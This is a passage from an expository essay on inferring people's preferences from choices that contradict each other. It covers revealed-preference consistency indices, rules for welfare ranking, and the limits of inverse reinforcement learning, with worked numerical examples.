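Their index is the lower limit of the values of *ε* for which some well-behaved utility function satisfies this condition for every purchase and every pair of goods. An *ε* of 0 means the usual condition holds, and values close to 1 allow almost any misjudgment.

The rice-and-milk shopper from the first section bought (2,5) on Monday, when milk cost twice as much as rice, and (5,2) on Tuesday, when it cost half as much. Suppose the shopper acted as if milk and rice had the same price as each other on both days. Each basket contains seven units, so both would have seemed equally expensive, and the contradiction disappears. The shopper would have been wrong about the price ratio by a factor of two each day, so *ε* is 1/2. A smaller error would not remove the contradiction, because milk would still have seemed more expensive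 than rice on Monday and cheaper on Tuesday.

de Clippel and Rozen proved that *ε* is never smaller than the gap between the CCEI and 1, which is 0.25 for this shopper. The two indices can still rank people differently. In the Dutch panel described earlier, they disagreed about which of two people was more rational in 15 percent of all pairs.

The index doesn't depend on what caused the discrepancy. De Clippel and Rozen mention errors in the recorded prices, differences in ripeness that a shopper can see and a researcher can't, and persuasive salespeople. The cause does matter for inferring the shopper's values. If the recorded price is wrong, the shopper may have made no error. If the shopper misread the price, their preferences may be unaffected, but inferring them requires knowing what price they had in mind. And if a salesperson changed how much they seemed to want the milk, the purchase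 is a poor guide to what they would want on another day.

Enough misperception can explain any set of choices, so misperception is a more convincing explanation if people misjudge in a systematic way. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, looked for such a pattern in an experiment where people divided money with someone else on 41 budgets. They identified the choices involved in the most violations and calculated what prices would have made those choices consistent. In these choices, most people tended to act as if prices were less extreme than they were. They found the same tendency in two earlier experiments.

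This could mean that people have stable preferences but underreact to prices. However, people who ignored prices could produce a similar pattern. With two goods, contradictions arise when someone buys too much of whichever good is expensive, so making the choices consistent usually requires lowering that good's price. The rice-and-milk shopper's prices also had to move toward the middle, and the example doesn't establish whether that shopper had stable preferences.

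### What revealed preference claims about the mind

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that none of this is a problem for the theory, because Samuelson designed it to avoid any account of what goes on in people's heads. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory can treat people *as if* they maximized something, if it predicts well. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a similar position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They hold that a utility function summarizes choices, and that evidence about psychology or the brain can't refute it.

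On this reading, the investor who follows the threshold rule does have the utility function that fits their investments, because having it just means choosing that way. Likewise, it doesn't matter that a social security number influenced what someone would pay for a keyboard, as long as the function describes what they buy. This position is coherent and is enough for many of economists' purposes. For example, a shop owner who wants to know how a small price change will affect sales doesn't need to know why customers buy milk.

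One objection is that even a summary of choices has to say what the options were, and this often depends on what the person believed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. A life with her was in fact available, but his choice doesn't reveal that he preferred death to it. An observer has to know what Romeo believed to describe his choice correctly. Similarly, in Sen's example of the dinner guest, the observer has to know the guest's aims.

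If "she values A more than B" means only that she chose A when she could have had B, it can't explain why she chose A or give any independent reason to think that A is better for her. We also can't infer from it what she would choose in other situations. Halevy and Mayraz note that nothing in the revealed preference approach guarantees that a utility function recovered from a person's choices will predict their choices in other problems, however closely related.

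A defender could answer that researchers should collect more kinds of choices, as the experiments on rules do without making any claim about mental states. Selecting transitivity, or choosing a rule over case-by-case decisions, is also a choice with money at stake. But when someone selects a rule and then breaks it, their choices conflict, and the researcher has to decide which one counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck give priority to the revised choices because people make them with more information. This is a sensible assumption about when people's choices reflect what they want, but researchers could not derive it from any summary of the choices.

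The summary reading can therefore support one part of value inference, predicting choices in situations like those already observed. To go further, a researcher has to assume that the choices came from something that will stay the same when the situation changes. The researcher can test that assumption by fitting a function in one setting and checking its predictions in another. In the keyboard experiment, the ranking of products would probably pass this check, but the dollar amounts would fail it once the students saw a different starting number. GARP can't distinguish the two because it only checks choices a person has already made.

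## What can be recovered from inconsistent choices?

Even consistent choices may not reveal which of two baskets a person prefers. Suppose a new shopper has 12 to spend each day, at the usual rice and milk prices of (1,2) on Monday and (2,1) on Tuesday. The shopper buys (8,2) on Monday and (2,8) on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost 18 on the other day, which is over budget, so neither is revealed preferred to the other. The choices pass GARP, but the shopper could prefer either basket.

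Hal Varian showed in 1982 how to work out what a finite set of consistent purchases reveals. Suppose someone takes 3 of the 8 kilos of rice out of Monday's basket. The shopper would need at least 1.5 litres of extra milk to make up for the loss, because the basket (5,3.5) would have cost exactly 12 on Monday and the shopper chose something else. The two purchases set no upper limit, so it is possible that no amount of milk would be enough.

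A third purchase can set an upper limit. On Wednesday rice costs 2 and milk costs 3, and the shopper spends 24 on (3,6). Monday's basket would have cost 22, so the shopper prefers Wednesday's. Varian's bounds also assume that a mixture of two baskets is at least as good as the worse of the two. Two-fifths of Monday's basket plus three-fifths of Wednesday's makes (5,4.4), which must therefore be at least as good as Monday's basket. This mixture has 2.4 litres more milk than Monday's basket, so the missing rice is worth at most 2.4 litres of milk. The lower limit is still 1.5 litres.

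The third purchase also settles the original question. Wednesday's basket would have cost exactly 12 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's basket is revealed preferred to Wednesday's and, through Wednesday's, to Monday's.

These bounds are meant for people who maximize utility. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that the bounds may give too little information about someone whose purchases form a cycle of three or more even though no two of them contradict each other, like the shopper with three goods in the first section.

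### Separating inconsistency from the wrong formula

When choices violate GARP, no utility function fits them exactly. Analysts usually add to the error by using a simple formula with one or two parameters. They do this because the function from Afriat's theorem needs two numbers for every purchase, which makes it hard to infer something like an attitude to risk. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2018) separates the error caused by inconsistent choices from the error caused by the simple formula.

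For each purchase, they find the cheapest basket, at the same prices, that a candidate utility function ranks at least as high as the one the person chose. The function's misfit for that purchase is the share of their spending the person would have saved by buying the cheapest basket instead.

An analyst could try to fit the formula kilos × litres to the original inconsistent shopper, who bought (2,5) and then (5,2). Monday's basket scores 10. About 4.5 kilos and 2.2 litres would also have scored 10 but cost 8.94 instead of 12, so the misfit is 3.06 out of 12, or 25.5 percent. Tuesday's calculation is the same with kilos and litres swapped, so the average misfit is also 25.5 percent.

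Halevy and colleagues proved that if the analyst could try every well-behaved utility function, the lowest achievable misfit would equal Varian's index. The misfit of any narrower family of functions therefore splits into two parts:

misfit = Varian's index + misspecification.

Varian's index for this shopper is 12.5 percent, and no formula can do better than that. The other 13 percentage points come from the analyst's choice of formula. (If the analyst looks only at the worst purchase instead of the average, the first part becomes 1 minus the CCEI.)

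A poor fit therefore doesn't show that a person is inconsistent. Halevy and colleagues fitted a two-parameter formula for risky choices to some of the Berkeley students described earlier. One parameter sets the weight on the better outcome, and the other sets ordinary risk aversion. One student passed GARP but had a misfit of 13.2 percent. Another violated GARP 114 times and had a misfit of only 5.6 percent, about half of it from inconsistency.

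In a new experiment, 203 people, mostly undergraduates, made 22 choices in a similar risk task. Halevy and colleagues could measure inconsistency well for 200 of them. For 149 of the 200, misspecification made up more than 90 percent of the misfit. Those 149 include the 92 who passed GARP, whose misfit is all misspecification by definition, but also about half of the other 108. Misspecification was usually small in absolute terms, at most 5 percent for 136 people.

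The software then fitted the same formula to each person's choices in two ways. One minimized the misfit measured in money, and the other, a standard method, minimized the distance between predicted and actual choices. The experiment tested the two fitted functions by giving each person nine new choices between a safe and a risky option, selected so that the functions made different predictions.

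The money-based function correctly predicted 54 percent of the 1,827 choices, a small but statistically reliable advantage. Its share rose to 62.5 percent among the 29 people who, according to both methods, gave extra weight to the better outcome. These figures don't measure how well either function predicts in general, because people saw only pairs for which the two functions predicted different choices. But the existence of such pairs shows that an analyst can infer different preferences from the same choices and the same formula, depending on how misfit is measured.

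### Keeping only uncontradicted comparisons

Another approach is to keep only the preferences that a person's choices never contradict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. In practice, the person must also have chosen A at least once when B was available. Otherwise, the rule could rank A and B above each other because the person never picked either.

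*Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) gives an example in which someone picks A from {A, B}, A from {A, B, C}, A from {A, D}, and D from {A, B, D}. The rule ranks A above B and C, and D above B. It doesn't rank A against D, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

If the data include every possible menu, the rule can't produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Whatever the person picked from the menu of all three, an option ranked above it was available, which contradicts one of those rankings. But if the data contain only pairs, and someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no choice contradicts any of the rankings, so the rule keeps all three and the cycle remains.

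Hiroki Nishimura's *transitive core* is stricter. It keeps A over B only if, for every third option X, the person chose X over B whenever they chose X over A, and chose A over X whenever they chose B over X. In the cycle of three pairs, it discards everything. In the example with four menus, it also discards A over C, because the person chose D over A but never chose D over C.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule also covers choices that depend on how someone presents the options. They call a feature of the situation an *ancillary condition* if it can affect the choice but shouldn't count when judging which outcome is better. Examples are a default option and an arbitrary number seen beforehand. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $55 after seeing a high one. The rule implies that the keyboard is worth more than $10 and less than $60 to the student,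 but it doesn't settle whether it is worth more than $30.

Bouacida and Martin tested how much both rules leave undecided in practice, using two datasets. In one, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. The plans came in two sets of four, and the students saw every possible menu from each set. The other dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone, grouped into 120 monthly baskets per person. Each month's menu consisted of those of the person's own 120 baskets that they could have afforded that month.

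Just over half of the students and all of the shoppers had cycles in their choices. The table covers only these people.

| | 54 students | 1,193 shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left per menu, Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |
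| People with cycles left, Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 0% | 19% |
| People with cycles left, transitive core | 0% | 0% |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule picked out a single plan from menus of two 80 percent of the time. It ranked all but one pair of plans for about half of the 54 students, but half of the pairs or fewer for 9 percent of them.

The shoppers' figures are weaker evidence about what people want, although they look even better. A basket from a month of high spending is often revealed preferred to one from a month of low spending, whatever the shopper's tastes, because the shopper could afford either basket in the first month but only the cheaper one in the second. Someone who bought food at random could therefore also end up with a nearly complete ranking. The menus also include only baskets the person bought.

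Bernheim and Rangel's rule loses a comparison between two options only when the person's choices contradict each other directly, with each option chosen while the other was available. Longer cycles do much less harm. Among the shoppers, the total number of cycles explained only 4 percent of the variation in the rule's precision, while the number of direct contradictions, together with two other factors, explained about two-thirds. The transitive core is more vulnerable, because it can lose all three comparisons in a cycle of three options that contains no direct contradiction.

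It also matters which options are in conflict, and these rules are least useful for people who waver between their favourites. Suppose a student ranks four plans A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the only direct contradiction is between A and B. Four of the 11 menus then have no single best option. If the contradiction is between C and D instead, only the menu with just those two plans is affected.

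### The ranking with the fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index, described in the first section, also identifies the ranking that places the fewest options above those the person chose. Because this ranking depends on how often each choice occurs, it can give the opposite answer to Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

Suppose someone makes 100 choices. They choose A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, C over A once, and B from a menu of all three once. The ranking A, B, C requires only two swaps, while every other ranking requires at least 49. But Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks C above A, because the person never chose A when C was available. The swaps ranking is more sensible if the single choice of C over A was a slip, but if that choice was deliberate, the ranking contradicts the only direct evidence about A and C.

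Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking under one main condition: for any two options, the person must choose the better one more often than the worse one across all menus that contain both. Any wrong ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Reversing them changes the count only where the menu contained both and the person chose one of them. Since the person chose the better one more often, the reversal lowers the count. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking, which must therefore have the lowest count.

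The condition holds in the Bradley–Terry model and in many other models of random error, but it can fail when people overlook options. Suppose someone prefers A to B but notices A only 30 percent of the time, while always noticing B. They will choose B 70 percent of the time, and the method will rank B above A. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest weighting some swaps more heavily in such cases, but the analyst has to get the weights from information other than the choices.

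The method also gives a misleading answer if a person has several rankings. The adviser in the earlier example ranks three meeting places differently depending on where she teaches that day. Over all her choices, each of her three daily rankings needs the same number of swaps. If she taught slightly more often on Mondays, her Monday ranking would need the fewest swaps, and the method would count many of her choices on other days as mistakes.

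*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) addresses this problem by allowing for a small number of preferences, each of which the person follows imperfectly. Adding preferences always explains more choices, so Liang penalizes both the number of preferences and the number of choices left unexplained. She shows that this method can recover the exact number of preferences.

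### Do welfare judgments need a model of mistakes?

Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require an explanation of why choices conflict, which they see as a strength. They think choices should guide judgments about a person's welfare in their own right, not as evidence of something else. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim objects that the alternatives rely on assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

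Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, and separately Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, replied that discarding every contradicted comparison could leave a very incomplete ranking. Sen's dinner guest, for example, takes an apple when there are two but not when there is only one. Under this rule, having an apple and having nothing are left unranked, although anyone who understands politeness can tell which would make the guest better off.

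Bouacida and Martin present their results as an answer to this objection, since the rules left only 1.3 to 1.6 options per menu without any model of mistakes. This is a good answer for the students' payment plans, where direct contradictions were fairly rare. They acknowledge that the rules may be less precise where someone deliberately manipulates how options appear. They also leave open whether the guidance is right. Because both rules are built never to contradict the choices they start from, the main measure of predictive power is how few options the rules leave, which doesn't show whether those options are good for the person.

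A rule can produce a precise ranking that is wrong. Suppose the person who prefers A but often overlooks it did so every time. They would always choose B, so both Bernheim and Rangel's rule and the swaps method would rank B above A. An analyst with a model of attention would conclude nothing about A. Bernheim and Rangel let researchers exclude choices made in confusion, but because these choices are consistent, researchers would need other evidence to identify them, such as a record of which options the person looked at.

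Even when choices conflict, they don't show which one to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel discuss people who choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, such as someone who plans to have fruit and then orders cake. One analyst might dismiss the cake as a lapse of self-control, while another might dismiss the plan, arguing that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle this, so by default their rule keeps both choices and ranks neither option above the other. Anyone who wants a more definite answer has to decide which choice was the mistake.

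## What does inconsistency do to inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a reward function whether or not a person's choices are consistent. The usual methods treat contradictions as noise and fit a compromise reward function, which may not describe what the person wanted in any situation. Researchers can infer the person's values more accurately if they know how the choices depart from those values, but they can't learn that from the choices alone.

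Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, and many engineers use it to make machines perform a task well. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used 110 million trips to estimate the route preferences of Google Maps users, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. In that application, the reward function only has to lead to good routes. Finding out what people value is harder, because a reward function can reproduce someone's behaviour and still be wrong about what they wanted.

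### From actions to rewards

IRL describes a person's surroundings as a set of *states*, such as the junctions of a road network, with some actions available in each. An action brings a reward and leads to another state, which sometimes depends on chance. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where the *discount factor* *γ* is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. IRL tries to infer the rewards from a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for a good policy given the rewards.

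To work backwards, the analyst needs a model of how people act on their rewards. The simplest model assumes that they always take the best action, so a single slip contradicts it. The *Boltzmann model* allows for slips by making better actions more likely:

probability of action *a* in state *s* = exp(*β*Q(*s*,*a*)) ÷ sum of exp(*β*Q(*s*,*b*)) over all available actions *b*.

Q(*s*,*a*) is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted rewards that follow if the person acts as well as possible from then on. *β* sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If the coast road has a Q of 5 and the motorway a Q of 4, a driver with a *β* of 1 takes the coast road 73 percent of the time, and a driver with a *β* of 3 takes it 95 percent of the time. A driver with a *β* of 0 picks at random. With only two actions, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal *β* times the gap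 in Q, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

By the 1980s, economists had developed nearly the same mathematics under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, which extends random utility models to sequences of choices. In their version the driver makes no mistakes and always picks the road with the highest total value. That total includes a momentary attraction the analyst can't see, such as a wish to look at the sea. If these hidden attractions follow a particular bell-like curve, the *extreme value distribution*, the choice probabilities exactly match the Boltzmann formula.

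Rawat and Rust show that the equivalence extends to planning ahead. A popular form of IRL, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that people get some extra reward for keeping their choices random. With a *β* of 1, it values arriving at the driver's junction at

ln(exp(5) + exp(4)) ≈ 5.31,

which is 0.31 more than the better road is worth. The economists' model gives the same 5.31, but there the extra 0.31 is what the driver gains on average from being able to follow the mood of the moment.

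When the driver takes the motorway 27 percent of the time, the cause could be error, a taste for variety, or a good reason that nobody recorded. For a single choice, all three explanations give the same odds from the same rewards, so how well the model fits the driver's choices can't show whether an inconsistent driver is making mistakes.

### Why one environment can't reveal inconsistency

Suppose an analyst knows what a driver would do at every junction of one road network. Some reward function makes the driver's route optimal, however strange it is. A constant reward makes every route optimal, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases.

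Excluding constant rewards doesn't help much, because the analyst can still assign a reward of 1 to whatever the driver does at each junction and 0 to everything else. In the Boltzmann model, a constant reward would predict random driving, so it usually wouldn't fit. But Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes each action is a trivial reward that always fits. For the coast road this is ln 0.73, or −0.31, and for the motorway ln 0.27, or −1.31. With a difference of 1 between them, the model predicts that the driver takes the coast road 73 percent of the time. This reward works at every junction at once because it gives every junction a value of 0, so the driver has nothing to plan for.

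A demonstration in one environment is in this respect like a single purchase, which can never violate GARP. The analyst can make it possible for behaviour to fail the test by restricting what can be rewarding. Suppose someone with two rooms always leaves whichever one they are in. If only being in a room can be rewarding, and one room is better, this person should stay in the better room, so the behaviour fits only if both rooms have the same reward. If moving can be rewarding too, the person may just like moving. As with Sen's dinner guest, whether the behaviour looks inconsistent depends on which differences the analyst allows to matter.

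The same freedom makes rewards ambiguous even for people who are perfectly consistent. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the analyst adds 5 to the reward for turning left towards the market square and subtracts 5 for leaving the square. Every route through the square gains and loses the same amount, so the predicted behaviour doesn't change. Now roadworks divert the left turn to another street. The altered reward function still adds 5 for turning left, but the driver never reaches the square, so the 5 is never subtracted. The original and altered reward functions can now predict different routes, although they predicted the same ones before the roadworks. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car with rewards learned in a city could fail in the countryside for this kind of reason.

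### What more environments add

Watching the same person in a second environment can resolve much of this ambiguity. With *S* states and *A* actions in each, a policy contains *S*(*A* − 1) independent probabilities, fewer than the *SA* rewards the analyst wants to know. A second environment doubles the number of probabilities but adds no new rewards if the person wants the same things in both. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Later work, also covered by Rawat and Rust, showed that watching experts with different planning horizons can also identify the discount factor.

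These results assume that the Boltzmann model is right and that the person knows where each action leads. With the extra data, the model may also fail to fit. If each state has three actions, two environments supply 4*S* independent probabilities but there are only 3*S* rewards to explain them, so there may be no reward function that fits them all. An analyst who looks only for the best fit could miss this failure and treat the leftover error as noise.

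*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) checks for consistency before inferring utility functions. The main example is a radar that adapts its signals to an approaching drone. The drone's manoeuvres take the place of prices, and the radar's responses that of purchases. The observer tests the responses with GARP and, if they pass, uses Afriat's inequalities to find a set of utility functions that the radar could be maximizing.

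When measurements are noisy, Krishnamurthy looks for the smallest adjustment that would make Afriat's inequalities solvable and compares it with what the noise could produce. The observer can also choose the manoeuvres to give the test more power. If the responses still fail the test, the CCEI and other indices from the first section measure how far they are from being consistent. A radar's designers can use the same indices to make it act just inconsistently enough to hide its aims.

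This approach requires the observer to know what trade-offs people face and to be able to vary them. Recordings of people driving or cooking seldom meet these conditions, so most IRL still relies on a model of the noise in people's choices.

### Averaging over a contradiction

An invented example shows what can go wrong when the contradictions aren't noise. Someone chooses cake over fruit 70 percent of the time when the dessert trolley arrives, but only 20 percent when ordering the day before. In the Boltzmann model with a *β* of 1, cake's reward minus fruit's is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, when the trolley arrives, and ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, the day before.

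An analyst who doesn't know that timing matters will pool the choices. If half come from each situation, cake is chosen 45 percent of the time, and the inferred gap is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. This describes someone who slightly prefers fruit, which isn't true of this person at the trolley or the day before. More data would only make the analyst more certain of −0.2.

Whether the gap is positive or negative depends on how the analyst collected the data. If 80 percent of the choices had come from the trolley, cake's share would have been 60 percent and the gap about +0.4, with no change in the person.

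An analyst who records the timing can fit a separate gap to each situation, which solves the prediction problem. But as Bernheim and Rangel accept, choices alone can't show which situation reveals what the person values. At least two theories of what went wrong fit the choices perfectly. One is that the person overweights immediate pleasure, so later benefits count for half. Fruit's benefits always come later, while cake's are immediate at the trolley. Another is that the person plans badly, imagining only half of the pleasure that the cake will bring.

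| Theory | Value of cake | Value of fruit | Predicted share choosing cake, on the spot | Predicted share choosing cake, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward gap, random noise | 0.2 less than fruit | 0.2 more than cake | 45% | 45% |
| Overweights immediate pleasure | 4.5 | 7.2 | 70% | 20% |
| Underestimates cake when planning | 4.5 | 3.6 | 70% | 20% |

An assistant that accepted the second theory would hide the dessert trolley, and one that accepted the third would cancel the fruit.

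### Can simplicity separate values from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't infer an irrational person's preferences by choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The analyst sees only the resulting policy.

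Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner connects them. The planner can simply ignore the rewards and always produce the policy that the person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann concentrate on three pairs that fit anyone:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does;
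- a perfectly perverse planner, which always picks the worst action, with a penalty for doing exactly what the person does.

To compare these pairs with a sensible account of the person, they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair. Applying the planner to the rewards gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above add almost nothing to a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. A sensible account is longer because it also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes.

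An analyst can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour. If the sensible account is changed so that every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever rewards it is given, it predicts the same behaviour and is hardly longer to describe. More observations don't help, because the argument already assumes that the analyst knows the person's whole policy.

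An AI system that doesn't know a person's reward function could perform badly by it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that whatever an AI system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest shortfall possible. Without further assumptions, the analyst can't rule out that the person has that reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept one possible reply, that simplicity depends on the programming language, and they call their claims semi-formal for this reason. They note that someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. But the designer would have to know that account already, so the reply doesn't give an analyst a way to find it.

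Another reply is that apparent biases may be sensible ways to use a limited brain. If so, the planner would be the best one available given the time and effort that thinking takes, and the analyst could work out what it is. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice. The approach would also wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

A more practical answer is to add an assumption. People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that go beyond behaviour. The added assumption can be modest. For example, economists studying professional tennis assume that servers want to win the game, and can then infer what the servers believe about where to serve. Another example is the rule that more is better, which makes GARP a meaningful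 test. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

IRL may still work, but the argument shows that every application of it contains a judgment about what counts as a mistake, even when the analyst picked the Boltzmann formula only because it was standard.

### How wrong can the model be?

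No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors affect the result. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to. The model in which people always act optimally is robust to none. The Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best action most often in each state, whatever the pattern of their other choices. This condition resembles the one under which Apesteguia and Ballester's method finds a person's true ranking.

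The person with the dessert trolley could easily fail this condition. If fruit is really better for them, then when the trolley arrives, they choose the worse option most often. Such mistakes are systematic, and the Boltzmann model treats them as preferences.

Identifying the best policy is also of limited use, because an AI system that can't carry out that policy has to choose the best of the others. The Boltzmann model ranks all the policies correctly only if the analyst's sole error is in *β*, which is harmless because it just rescales the rewards.

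All these guarantees require the analyst to know the discount factor and the consequences of each action exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that any error in either, however small, makes the analyst's answer almost unrelated to the truth for some reward functions. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that values close to the true ones would give similar results.

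A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a much larger error in the inferred value of a chore with large costs and benefits. Suppose a chore costs 1,000 units of reward now and brings 1,010 a year later. At the person's real discount factor of 0.99, the benefit is worth 999.9 today, so the chore has a net value of −0.1 and the person does it a little less than half the time. An analyst who knows the cost but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 would infer a later benefit of about 1,020 from the same choices. At the real discount factor, that benefit would be worth about 1,010 today, for a net value of about +10. An assistant with these inferred rewards and the correct discount factor would give up something worth 5 to the person to get the chore done.

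Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so errors of this size are realistic. The theorem doesn't show how often people's actual rewards are this finely balanced.

Skalse and Abate also proved that no *continuous* model of behaviour (one in which slightly different rewards lead to slightly different policies) guarantees a good answer when the observed policy is slightly off. Someone who chooses tea 50.1 percent of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9 percent of the time have opposite preferences, but an analyst could hardly tell them apart. This result seems less alarming, because the measure of error ignores how strong a preference is and so counts reversing a tiny one as the largest possible mistake, even though the person would barely notice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that a looser one might allow better guarantees.

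### Do small errors matter in practice?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, a person could behave almost exactly as the analyst assumes and still have very different rewards from the ones the analyst infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the behaviour only at the precise actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly those actions.

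Their positive result needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate goes up, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model of behaviour.

The number *c* is larger when choices respond more sharply to rewards. The error in the model is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the states the person visits. So as the analyst's model of behaviour improves, the bound on the error in the rewards shrinks in proportion to the model's error.

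Hong and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where a traveller could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer trip to a goal worth more. Some simulated travellers overestimated their control over where they went, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases small biases led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model of near-perfect play therefore gave the wrong position for the landing pad. Hong and colleagues then trained a program to imitate the players. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

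These experiments are encouraging, but in each one the analyst had to infer only a single number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. This also explains why small errors in the discount factor could be harmless here but disastrous in Skalse and Abate's theorem. The theorem allows any reward function, including ones with huge positive and negative rewards that nearly cancel, whereas in the maze the analyst already knew everything about the rewards except one value. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and that nobody knows how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

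Small errors therefore seem tolerable when the analyst knows most of what a person wants and has to fill in a detail. The analyst has much less reason for confidence when the reward function could be almost anything, as it could for human values in general.

Some errors are large from the start. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan's finding that the inferred rewards can be catastrophically wrong if the analyst is mistaken about which options the person had. Hausman's Romeo is an extreme case of this mistake.

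### Learning from mistakes

An analyst who does know how someone errs can make use of the errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds specific biases into the model of the planner, including false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a delay matters more the closer it is to the present, so someone can plan to have fruit and then take cake. The method estimates the biases and the preferences together, so it can attribute repeated bad choices to a bias, where a model with only random noise would attribute them to preferences.

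*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for them. An analyst who correctly identified the cake-eater's bias would therefore generally still need other evidence about what the cake-eater wants.

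In other cases, biased behaviour reveals more than rational behaviour does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared rational and irrational simulated people in three environments, giving the analyst a correct model of how each person chose. For some kinds and amounts of irrationality, the analyst inferred the irrational people's rewards more accurately than the rational people's.

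Suppose a restaurant meal worth 10 is a long walk away, and a snack bar is on the corner. A patient person walks to the restaurant whether the snack is worth 1, 3 or 5, so their choice doesn't reveal which. A short-sighted person who values the distant meal at only 40 percent of its worth, or 4, stops for the snack only if it is worth 5. An analyst who knows the person is short-sighted learns something about the snack's value whether or not they stop. If the person stops, an analyst who assumes they are patient will wrongly conclude that the snack is worth more than 10.

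Chan and colleagues add that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. That is likely true, but their result depends on having the correct model, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it.

People may also choose inconsistently because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, using the example of someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the person's favourite by guessing whatever they chose last. But the paper proves that no method can reliably recover how much the person likes everything else, because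 someone who settles on thrillers stops providing evidence about comedies and documentaries.

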